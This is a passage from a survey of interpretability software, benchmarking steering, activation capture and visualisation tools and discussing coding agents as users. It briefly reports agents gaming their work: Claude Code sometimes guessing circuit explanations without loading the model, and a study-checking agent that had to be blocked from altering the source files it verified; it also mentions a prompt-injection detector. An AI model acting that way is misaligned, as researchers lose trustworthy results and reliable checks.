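Blum and colleagues ran nine of the surveyed methods on models with 8 to 123 billion parameters, though one works only on mixture-of-experts models. On average, an app reduced throughput by 1.8%. Six apps running together on Llama-3.1-8B reduced it by 9.7%.

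Steering one layer of that model added 1.2% to the time per token, compared with 154% for NNsight and 443% for TransformerLens. Blum and colleagues ran TransformerLens only once, so its figure is less certain than the others.

Sparse autoencoders require much more GPU computation than steering or a small probe, because they multiply every token's activation by a very large matrix. Running one on a single layer increased the mean time between tokens by 2.6 to 9.1%, and running them on five layers increased it by 13.5 to 42.8%. Throughput fell by up to 29.9%, partly because the autoencoders left less memory for the KV cache.

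A method that needs only a few features can skip computing the rest. The system in *Language Model Security Modules*, for example, computes only the 15 features it uses out of 262,144 in one of its autoencoders. This works because each feature has its own row in the encoder matrix and, with an activation function such as ReLU, its value doesn't depend on the other features. It doesn't work for autoencoders that keep only the $k$ largest features, because finding the largest requires computing all of them.

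### Returning memory to the KV cache

Turning off an autoencoder's operations saves computation but not memory. A recorded graph contains fixed memory addresses, so the engine can't simply free the space for other uses. OrigaMI works around this with virtual memory, which lets the same address refer to different physical memory at different times.

At start-up, vLLM's cache for each layer gets a longer range of addresses than it has memory for. When an operator turns an autoencoder off, OrigaMI copies its weights to the CPU and attaches the freed memory to the unused end of those ranges. This gives the engine more blocks for keys and values without changing the addresses in the graph. To turn the autoencoder back on, OrigaMI interrupts the most recent requests until enough memory is free, moves the remaining cache blocks together and restores the weights.

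Blum and colleagues tested this with five autoencoders on Llama-3.1-70B, the same setup as in the first section. Turning off the operations raised the rate of completed requests by 12%, and returning the memory raised it by another 20%. Turning the autoencoders back on interrupted 15 requests, while a simpler method would have interrupted every request.

This matters most to a service that uses autoencoders only occasionally. A researcher who runs one experiment at a time could restart vLLM instead. OrigaMI doesn't yet support different apps for requests that share a cached prefix, so a steered and an unsteered copy of the same prompt could interfere with each other.

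### vLLM Hook: from Python hooks to recorded operations

vLLM Hook shows what moving into the graph changes, because its developers rewrote it for this purpose. Version 0, from March 2026, used Python hooks and copied each activation to the CPU before the model could continue. Yu and colleagues included it in their vLLM test. At just one request per second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 milliseconds in plain vLLM. They put the increase at 10 to 15 times, though these times imply at most a sevenfold increase for the model with the slowest baseline. Each later token took five to eight times as long as normal.

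*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version of the software, released in November. The software reserves a fixed buffer for each layer and, by default, records the capturing and steering operations in vLLM's CUDA graphs. PyTorch hooks remain available for places the recorded operations don't cover, but only in eager mode. The new version also uses vLLM's rewritten model runner, which could break older plug-ins.

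Ko and colleagues write that the overhead during decoding is now small, but they don't give any timings. The results for version 0 are weak evidence about version 1, so they don't justify rejecting it.

Of the three "workers", one saves hidden states, one saves queries and keys, and one steers the model. A JSON file specifies which layers, heads and token positions they use. An optional "analyzer" then turns the saved data into a result. One of the examples detects prompt injection, in which text from a user or a document is meant to override the model's instructions. It measures how much a few chosen heads attend to the original instruction, and a low value suggests an injection.

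Saving queries and keys is another way to get attention patterns despite FlashAttention. The researcher can compute the patterns later, and only for the heads that matter. For a 2,048-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B at 16-bit precision, the queries and keys of all layers take 0.67 GB, while the patterns take 8.6 GB. The gap widens with longer prompts because queries and keys grow linearly with prompt length, while patterns grow quadratically.

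*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) used this approach to study what search agents attend to. The study ran each agent's full history through vLLM once and saved the queries and keys at every position. One pass was enough because a token's query and key don't depend on later tokens. The larger model was split across two GPUs, so each GPU saved the queries and keys for its own attention heads, and a script joined them afterwards.

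Capturing queries and keys can slightly change the model's output, so if a study depends on the exact wording of the answers, researchers should generate those answers first without capture.

### vLLM's own hidden-state extraction

vLLM's built-in extraction, which the section on vLLM-Lens described, needs no plug-in. The response to each request contains the path of a file with the token IDs and hidden states. Schmitt-Ulms recommends asking for a single output token, because the file covers only the prompt.

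The example for Qwen3-8B uses "layer" 36, although the model's 36 layers are numbered 0 to 35. The numbers therefore seem to count completed layers, so the residual stream after Llama's layer 16 would be number 17. Comparing one vector with the output of the plain hook script would show whether this is right.

The hidden states also take up space in the KV cache. Each saved layer of Llama-3.1-8B needs 8 KiB per token, compared with 128 KiB for the token's keys and values across all layers. Saving four layers reduces the number of tokens that fit by a fifth, and saving all 32 reduces it by two thirds.

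The developers of both DMI-Lib and vLLM Hook have compared their tools with this feature. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* gives the loss of prefill throughput for Qwen3-4B on an A100, without the cost of storing the data:

| Batch size | vLLM's extraction | DMI-Lib |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 34.9% | 10.7% |
| 8 | 40.1% | 6.9% |
| 16 | 41.1% | 2.4% |
| 32 | 41.7% | 2.7% |

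In this test, DMI-Lib captured about 13 times as much data per token, including queries, keys and MLP activations. Its advantage was small with one prompt at a time.

IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the code repository as it stood before version 1, reports that vLLM Hook is much faster than vLLM's own feature when the researcher needs only the last token, as for a last-token probe. vLLM Hook's running time then doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, whereas vLLM's own feature saves every token. When both tools save every token, IBM reports that they produce the same numerical values and that vLLM Hook uses less GPU memory.

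Both comparisons date from the feature's early days, and Schmitt-Ulms writes that faster connectors are on the way.

### EasySteer and the choice of baseline

EasySteer (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) specialises in steering and offers more ways to do it than the other tools. It is built on vLLM and wraps each layer in a module that changes the hidden states after the layer has run. Researchers can limit steering to certain tokens, positions or phases, and combine several vectors. The package includes ready-made vectors for eight kinds of behaviour, such as refusal, personality and writing style.

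Their speed test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters on an A6000 GPU, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. They set the steering vectors to zero so all the tools would generate answers of the same length. The table gives tokens per second. pyreft and repeng are older steering libraries based on Transformers.

| Setup | One request at a time | Many requests |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM without steering | 67.8 | 7,563 |
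| EasySteer, one layer | 58.6 | 7,244 |
| EasySteer, all 28 layers | 56.8 | 7,074 |
| EasySteer, three vectors on all layers | 52.3 | 6,854 |
| pyreft, all layers | 27.9 | 653 |
| repeng, all layers | 34.7 | 317 |

With many requests, EasySteer was 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng. With one request at a time, it was only about twice as fast as pyreft and 1.6 times as fast as repeng, so most of its advantage comes from vLLM's batching rather than its method of steering.

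According to these figures, steering all layers reduces vLLM's throughput by only 6.5%. But when Blum and colleagues ran four methods on Llama-3.1-8B in EasySteer's eager mode, throughput fell by 56 to 82% and the mean time between tokens rose by 148 to 510%.

The baselines may explain the disagreement. Blum and colleagues compared EasySteer with vLLM running its CUDA graphs. In the test by Xu and colleagues, plain vLLM took almost 15 milliseconds per token for a single request. Reading the weights of such a small model from an A6000's memory takes only about 4 milliseconds, so their baseline was probably running eagerly too. In that case, their 6.5% measures the overhead of steering in an engine already running without CUDA graphs.

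EasySteer has since gained a mode that records steering in the graph. Blum and colleagues found this mode about as fast as OrigaMI for adding a single vector. More complicated steering falls back to running as Python between recorded pieces of the graph, which reduced throughput by up to 39%. The mode can't run probes or conditional steering.

The baseline for timing these tools should therefore be vLLM at its default settings, without `enforce_eager=True`, and every run should generate the same number of tokens. A second vLLM run with that option on shows how much of a tool's overhead comes from losing the graphs. For Llama-3.1-8B, both runs take only a few minutes.

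## Prototyping and visualisation: CircuitsVis, Neuronpedia and Murano

The patching experiment runs in a fraction of a second, so the researcher spends nearly all their time writing the script, debugging it and interpreting the result.

### What makes a tool quick to work with

Short code helps most at the start of a project. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes InterpKit, a beta tool that runs a whole steering experiment with one command. The command loads a model, builds a steering vector from two contrasting words and prints the model's text with and without steering. Experiments that no command covers still need ordinary code.

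Early checks save waiting. NNsight's `scan()` runs a block on fake, data-free tensors, so a researcher can check a shape before loading 16 GB of weights:

```python
with model.scan("The Colosseum is in"):
    shape = nnsight.save(model.model.layers[16].output.shape)
```

If the layer returned a tuple, this would fail immediately, because tuples have no shape attribute. Code that depends on an activation's value, such as the conditional refusal method, still needs a real run.

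Stable names let researchers reuse a script on another model, and they keep tutorials from going out of date. But names are hard to keep stable. NNsight has renamed its main class for language models, and TransformerLens may drop its old hook names in version 4.

There is little evidence on which library is easiest to use. Issue lists show what existing users complain about. For example, Larson calls adding new models the biggest pain point of TransformerLens 1 and 2, citing the growing number of requests for specific models. But people who gave up on a library rarely file issues. Larson also announced a user survey in April 2026, which could reach more people. The Ansbach pilot's rating of 4.2 out of 5 came from only a few participants, and the pilot included no rival tool for comparison.

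The ARENA course, where many newcomers learn interpretability, has taught mostly with TransformerLens, so the library has many worked exercises. But the choice may only reflect what was available when the course began. Most other claims about ease of use are developers' opinions of their own tools.

### One attention pattern, from tensor to picture

CircuitsVis draws interactive pictures inside a notebook. Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *CircuitsVis*, wrote the pictures in React, a JavaScript library for web interfaces, and added short Python functions that pass data to them. With the TransformerLens model from earlier, this code draws the attention patterns of layer 20:

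```python
import circuitsvis as cv

prompt = "The Colosseum is in"
name = "blocks.20.attn.hook_pattern"
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt, names_filter=name)
pattern = cache[name][0].float().cpu()
tokens = model.to_str_tokens(prompt)
cv.attention.attention_patterns(tokens=tokens, attention=pattern)
```

The index `[0]` selects the only prompt in the batch. If the prompt has seven tokens, `pattern` has the shape 32 × 7 × 7, with one square table per head. Each row represents the token that attends, and each column represents a token it attends to. A stronger colour means a larger weight, and the upper right half is blank.

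The bottom row is the useful one for the landmark experiment. If patching layer 16 had little effect, a later head that still copies the city would have a strongly coloured cell in that row, under one of the tokens of "Colosseum". The picture doesn't show what the head copies, so the next step is to patch that head's output.

CircuitsVis can also colour each token in a text according to a number, with `cv.tokens.colored_tokens(tokens, values)`. This suits a lie-detection probe, because it shows which words raised the score rather than only the average score. By default, the visualisations load their JavaScript from the internet, so they may stay blank on a cluster without a connection.

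Researchers who don't use TransformerLens can try BertViz. The example in *BertViz* takes the attention tensors from a Hugging Face model's output and passes them to `model_view` with the token strings. Researchers who want to compare many heads or models can use *pattern-lens*, which saves attention patterns from TransformerLens models and displays them in a web interface.

Attention on a single prompt can give a misleading idea of what a head does, so Anthropic's HeadVis shows a head's attention on many examples from a dataset. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes using it on a head that measures line width by counting characters since the last newline. The same head also joins the pieces of split words and years. For example, the tokeniser splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. Someone who looked only at line breaks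 would have missed this. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026), the public version of HeadVis covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

Inference engines make these pictures harder to produce because FlashAttention never stores the pattern. If a tool such as vLLM Hook has saved one layer's queries `q` and keys `k`, the researcher can compute it afterwards:

```python
k = k.repeat_interleave(4, dim=0)
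scores = q.float() @ k.float().transpose(-1, -2) / 128 ** 0.5
future = torch.ones_like(scores, dtype=torch.bool).triu(1)
pattern = scores.masked_fill(future, float("-inf")).softmax(-1)
```

Here `q` has the shape 32 × tokens × 128 and `k` has the shape 8 × tokens × 128. The first line repeats each key for the four heads that share it. Both tensors must be taken after the rotation that encodes position, or the pattern will be wrong. FlashInspect's partial output would also work for a picture, since the weights it leaves out are too small to see.

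Long prompts are hard to display even with the full pattern. At 2,048 tokens, one head's table has 4.2 million cells, about twice the number of pixels on an ordinary HD screen, so it's better to draw only the part around the tokens of interest.

### Neuronpedia: features, steering and graphs in a browser

CircuitsVis draws whatever tensor it receives, while Neuronpedia stores results that would take a long time to compute. Each feature's page shows the texts that activate it most strongly, how often it is active and which output tokens it promotes. Visitors can also test the feature on their own text. Making a page requires running a trained sparse autoencoder over a large corpus. Neuronpedia hosts more than five terabytes of this data, and users can search over 50 million features and vectors by meaning or by their response to a text.

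The autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B are among them. The SAELens example in the section on circuit-tracer returned the index numbers of ten features that distinguish the Louvre prompt from the Colosseum prompt. The Neuronpedia pages for those features would show whether any respond to Paris or France in general.

Language models write many of the labels on these pages. One Neuronpedia (2025) page, for a feature in Gemma-2-9B, has labels from two models, and both labels relate the feature to engines. This agreement is encouraging, but both models may have seen similar examples, so it's still worth testing the feature on texts where the label implies it will be inactive.

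Steering a model on Neuronpedia needs no code. The user picks a feature or supplies a vector, sets its strength and compares the answers. This works only for models that Neuronpedia hosts, and the prompts leave the user's computer. The software has been open source since March 2025, so a group with confidential prompts could run its own copy.

Neuronpedia is also the usual place to look at attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced it as the interactive front end for circuit-tracer. According to Neuronpedia, researchers can also upload graphs made with other methods or models, as long as the JSON file follows a published format.

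Ordinary attribution graphs don't show why an attention head attended where it did. A newer type of graph from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University adds sparse attention features, which appear as triangles beside the round transcoder features. Selecting a triangle lists the features that most influenced where it attended. When Lin and colleagues announced this in April 2026, it worked only for Qwen3-1.7B.

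Google's Learning Interpretability Tool is designed for datasets. It opens in a browser or notebook and displays a table of examples beside the model's predictions, with views for attention, embeddings and the importance of each input word. To connect a TransformerLens model, the user has to write a wrapper that declares the model's inputs and outputs and returns those outputs for each example. That is too much work for a single landmark prompt, but worthwhile for finding which of several hundred landmarks the model places in the wrong city.

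### Interpreto: attributions and concepts

Interpreto packages two kinds of explanation for Hugging Face models. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, include ten attribution methods, which score how much each input word contributed to an output. Occlusion, the simplest, hides one word at a time and measures the change:

```python
from interpreto import Occlusion, plot_attributions

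explainer = Occlusion(model, tok)
scores = explainer.explain("The Colosseum is in", " Rome")
plot_attributions(scores[0])
```

The notebook then displays the prompt with each word shaded by its score. For longer answers, the reader can click on an output word to see which earlier words influenced it. Here "Colosseum" would almost certainly score highest, but that doesn't show which layer of the model turns it into a city. Scoring input words is more informative when the reason for an answer isn't obvious, such as when a classifier mislabels a review.

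The second kind of explanation is based on concepts, which are recurring patterns in the activations. Interpreto collects activations through NNsight, learns the concepts, labels them and can estimate their influence on the output. In one example, it finds 20 concepts in Qwen3-0.6B from 100 news articles and has a small GPT model label them, all in under three minutes on a 10 GB gaming GPU. The labels include "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities", so it's hard to tell some of the concepts apart. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that such labels can be vague, and that nobody can reliably tell whether the model, the concepts or the labels are at fault.

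Interpreto doesn't cover circuits, and its developers don't plan to add them.

### Murano: whole studies as pipelines

A typical study records activations, finds components that seem to matter, changes them and measures the result. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, present a framework that turns each of these operations into a step. Each step declares which named results it needs and which it produces, and a pipeline runs the steps in order. With imports left out, a logit lens on the Colosseum prompt looks roughly like this:

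```python
model = MuranoModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
results = Pipeline([
    LoadPrompts(["The Colosseum is in"]),
    LogitLens(model),
]).run()
plot_logit_lens(results["logit_lens"])
```

The picture shows which token each layer would predict if the model stopped there, so it suggests where " Rome" first appears.

Murano also uses a single format for component addresses. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. One step can save a list of addresses and another can patch the components at those addresses, without translating between two libraries' names. However, not every step accepts every kind of address.

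Before any step runs, `Pipeline.validate()` checks that each step will find the results it needs. It checks names and declared types but not tensor shapes. Steps that use the model usually take it as an argument, so the model has normally loaded before this check runs.

Bayat Makou and colleagues counted the statements in the core code of three experiments, leaving out imports and shared setup:

| Experiment | Murano | Alternative |
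|---|---|---|
| Patching every attention head in GPT-2 Small | 17 | 35 with NNsight |
| Adding a "truth direction" to Llama-2-13B | 10 | 14 with NNsight |
| Finding and steering with an SAE feature | 13 | 24 with SAELens |

They point out that these counts don't measure usability. A researcher may find a longer script easier to debug because every operation is visible.

The first two experiments reproduce published studies. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, Murano found the same three heads that promote the right name and the same two that work against it. Another published result, on the heads that feed these three, held for only two of them. Replacing the outputs of all three with their averages barely changed the logit difference, from 3.48 to 3.52. This may be because of backup heads, which the original study found take over when these three are missing.

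In the truth study, adding the direction to false statements closed 88% of the gap between the scores for true and false statements, compared with 85% in the original. Probe accuracies differed by up to 10.5 percentage points. Murano therefore reproduces the main findings, but not the exact numbers.

In the paper's comparison table, Murano is the only library with built-in support for all seven kinds of operation. Murano's developers chose the categories, and the table records which features are documented, not how well they work. Murano accesses models through nnterp and NNsight, so it shares their limits and may break when either changes.

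### Coding agents as users

Researchers increasingly ask coding agents to write these scripts, which makes short code less important and up-to-date documentation more important. An agent that learned from old examples may write NNsight code in the style that version 0.5 replaced. NDIF therefore publishes six sets of instructions, called "skills", that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can load. They cover topics such as activation patching and steering. In January 2026 a contributor proposed a benchmark of 17 tasks for comparing agents with and without the skills. It checks for outdated syntax, but NDIF's page for the proposal gives no scores.

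Other developers also expect agents to do part of the work. Larson planned a tool in which Claude drafts a TransformerLens adapter from the name of a Hugging Face architecture, and Claude has since helped add dozens of adapters. Lin expects users to work with interp-engine through agents. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *vllm lens* that agents add hooks to its plug-in fairly easily but struggle to reason about vLLM's internals. Adding a hook can require that reasoning, since the hook has to find the right rows in a mixed batch.

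The best test so far is in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026). It tested agents on 84 circuits in small transformers whose workings were known in advance. Using helper functions based on TransformerLens, the agents had to label each component's role and work out what the whole circuit did.

| Model | Code that ran without an error | Correct role labels | Correct circuit descriptions |
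|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 79% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 62% | 67% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 74% | 63% |

The agents' common errors included wrong tensor shapes, misused TransformerLens functions and positions off by one because of the beginning-of-sequence token. People make the same mistakes, so clearer error messages and shape checks would help both people and agents. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but nearly half its code failed. Newer models probably do better. The test used only one library, so it can't show whether agents work better with TransformerLens or NNsight.

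Code can run without performing the intended experiment. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code without a fixed procedure. It described them as accurately as the same model did when following the procedure, but it changed an activation to test its explanation in only 15 cases. In four cases it never loaded the model and guessed from the example inputs and outputs. A researcher who delegates the landmark experiment should therefore check that the script patches layer 16, as well as whether the answer sounds right.

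Developers disagree about how much freedom to give an agent. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* calls access to a live notebook the most important tool Goodfire has found for such work. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* instead gives the agent a few fixed tools modelled on Neuronpedia, because notebook sessions cost more. Both views are based on experience rather than controlled comparisons. It's wise to restrict which files an agent with a notebook can edit. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an agent that checks interpretability studies by rerunning their code. Its developers had to block it from changing the source files it was checking.
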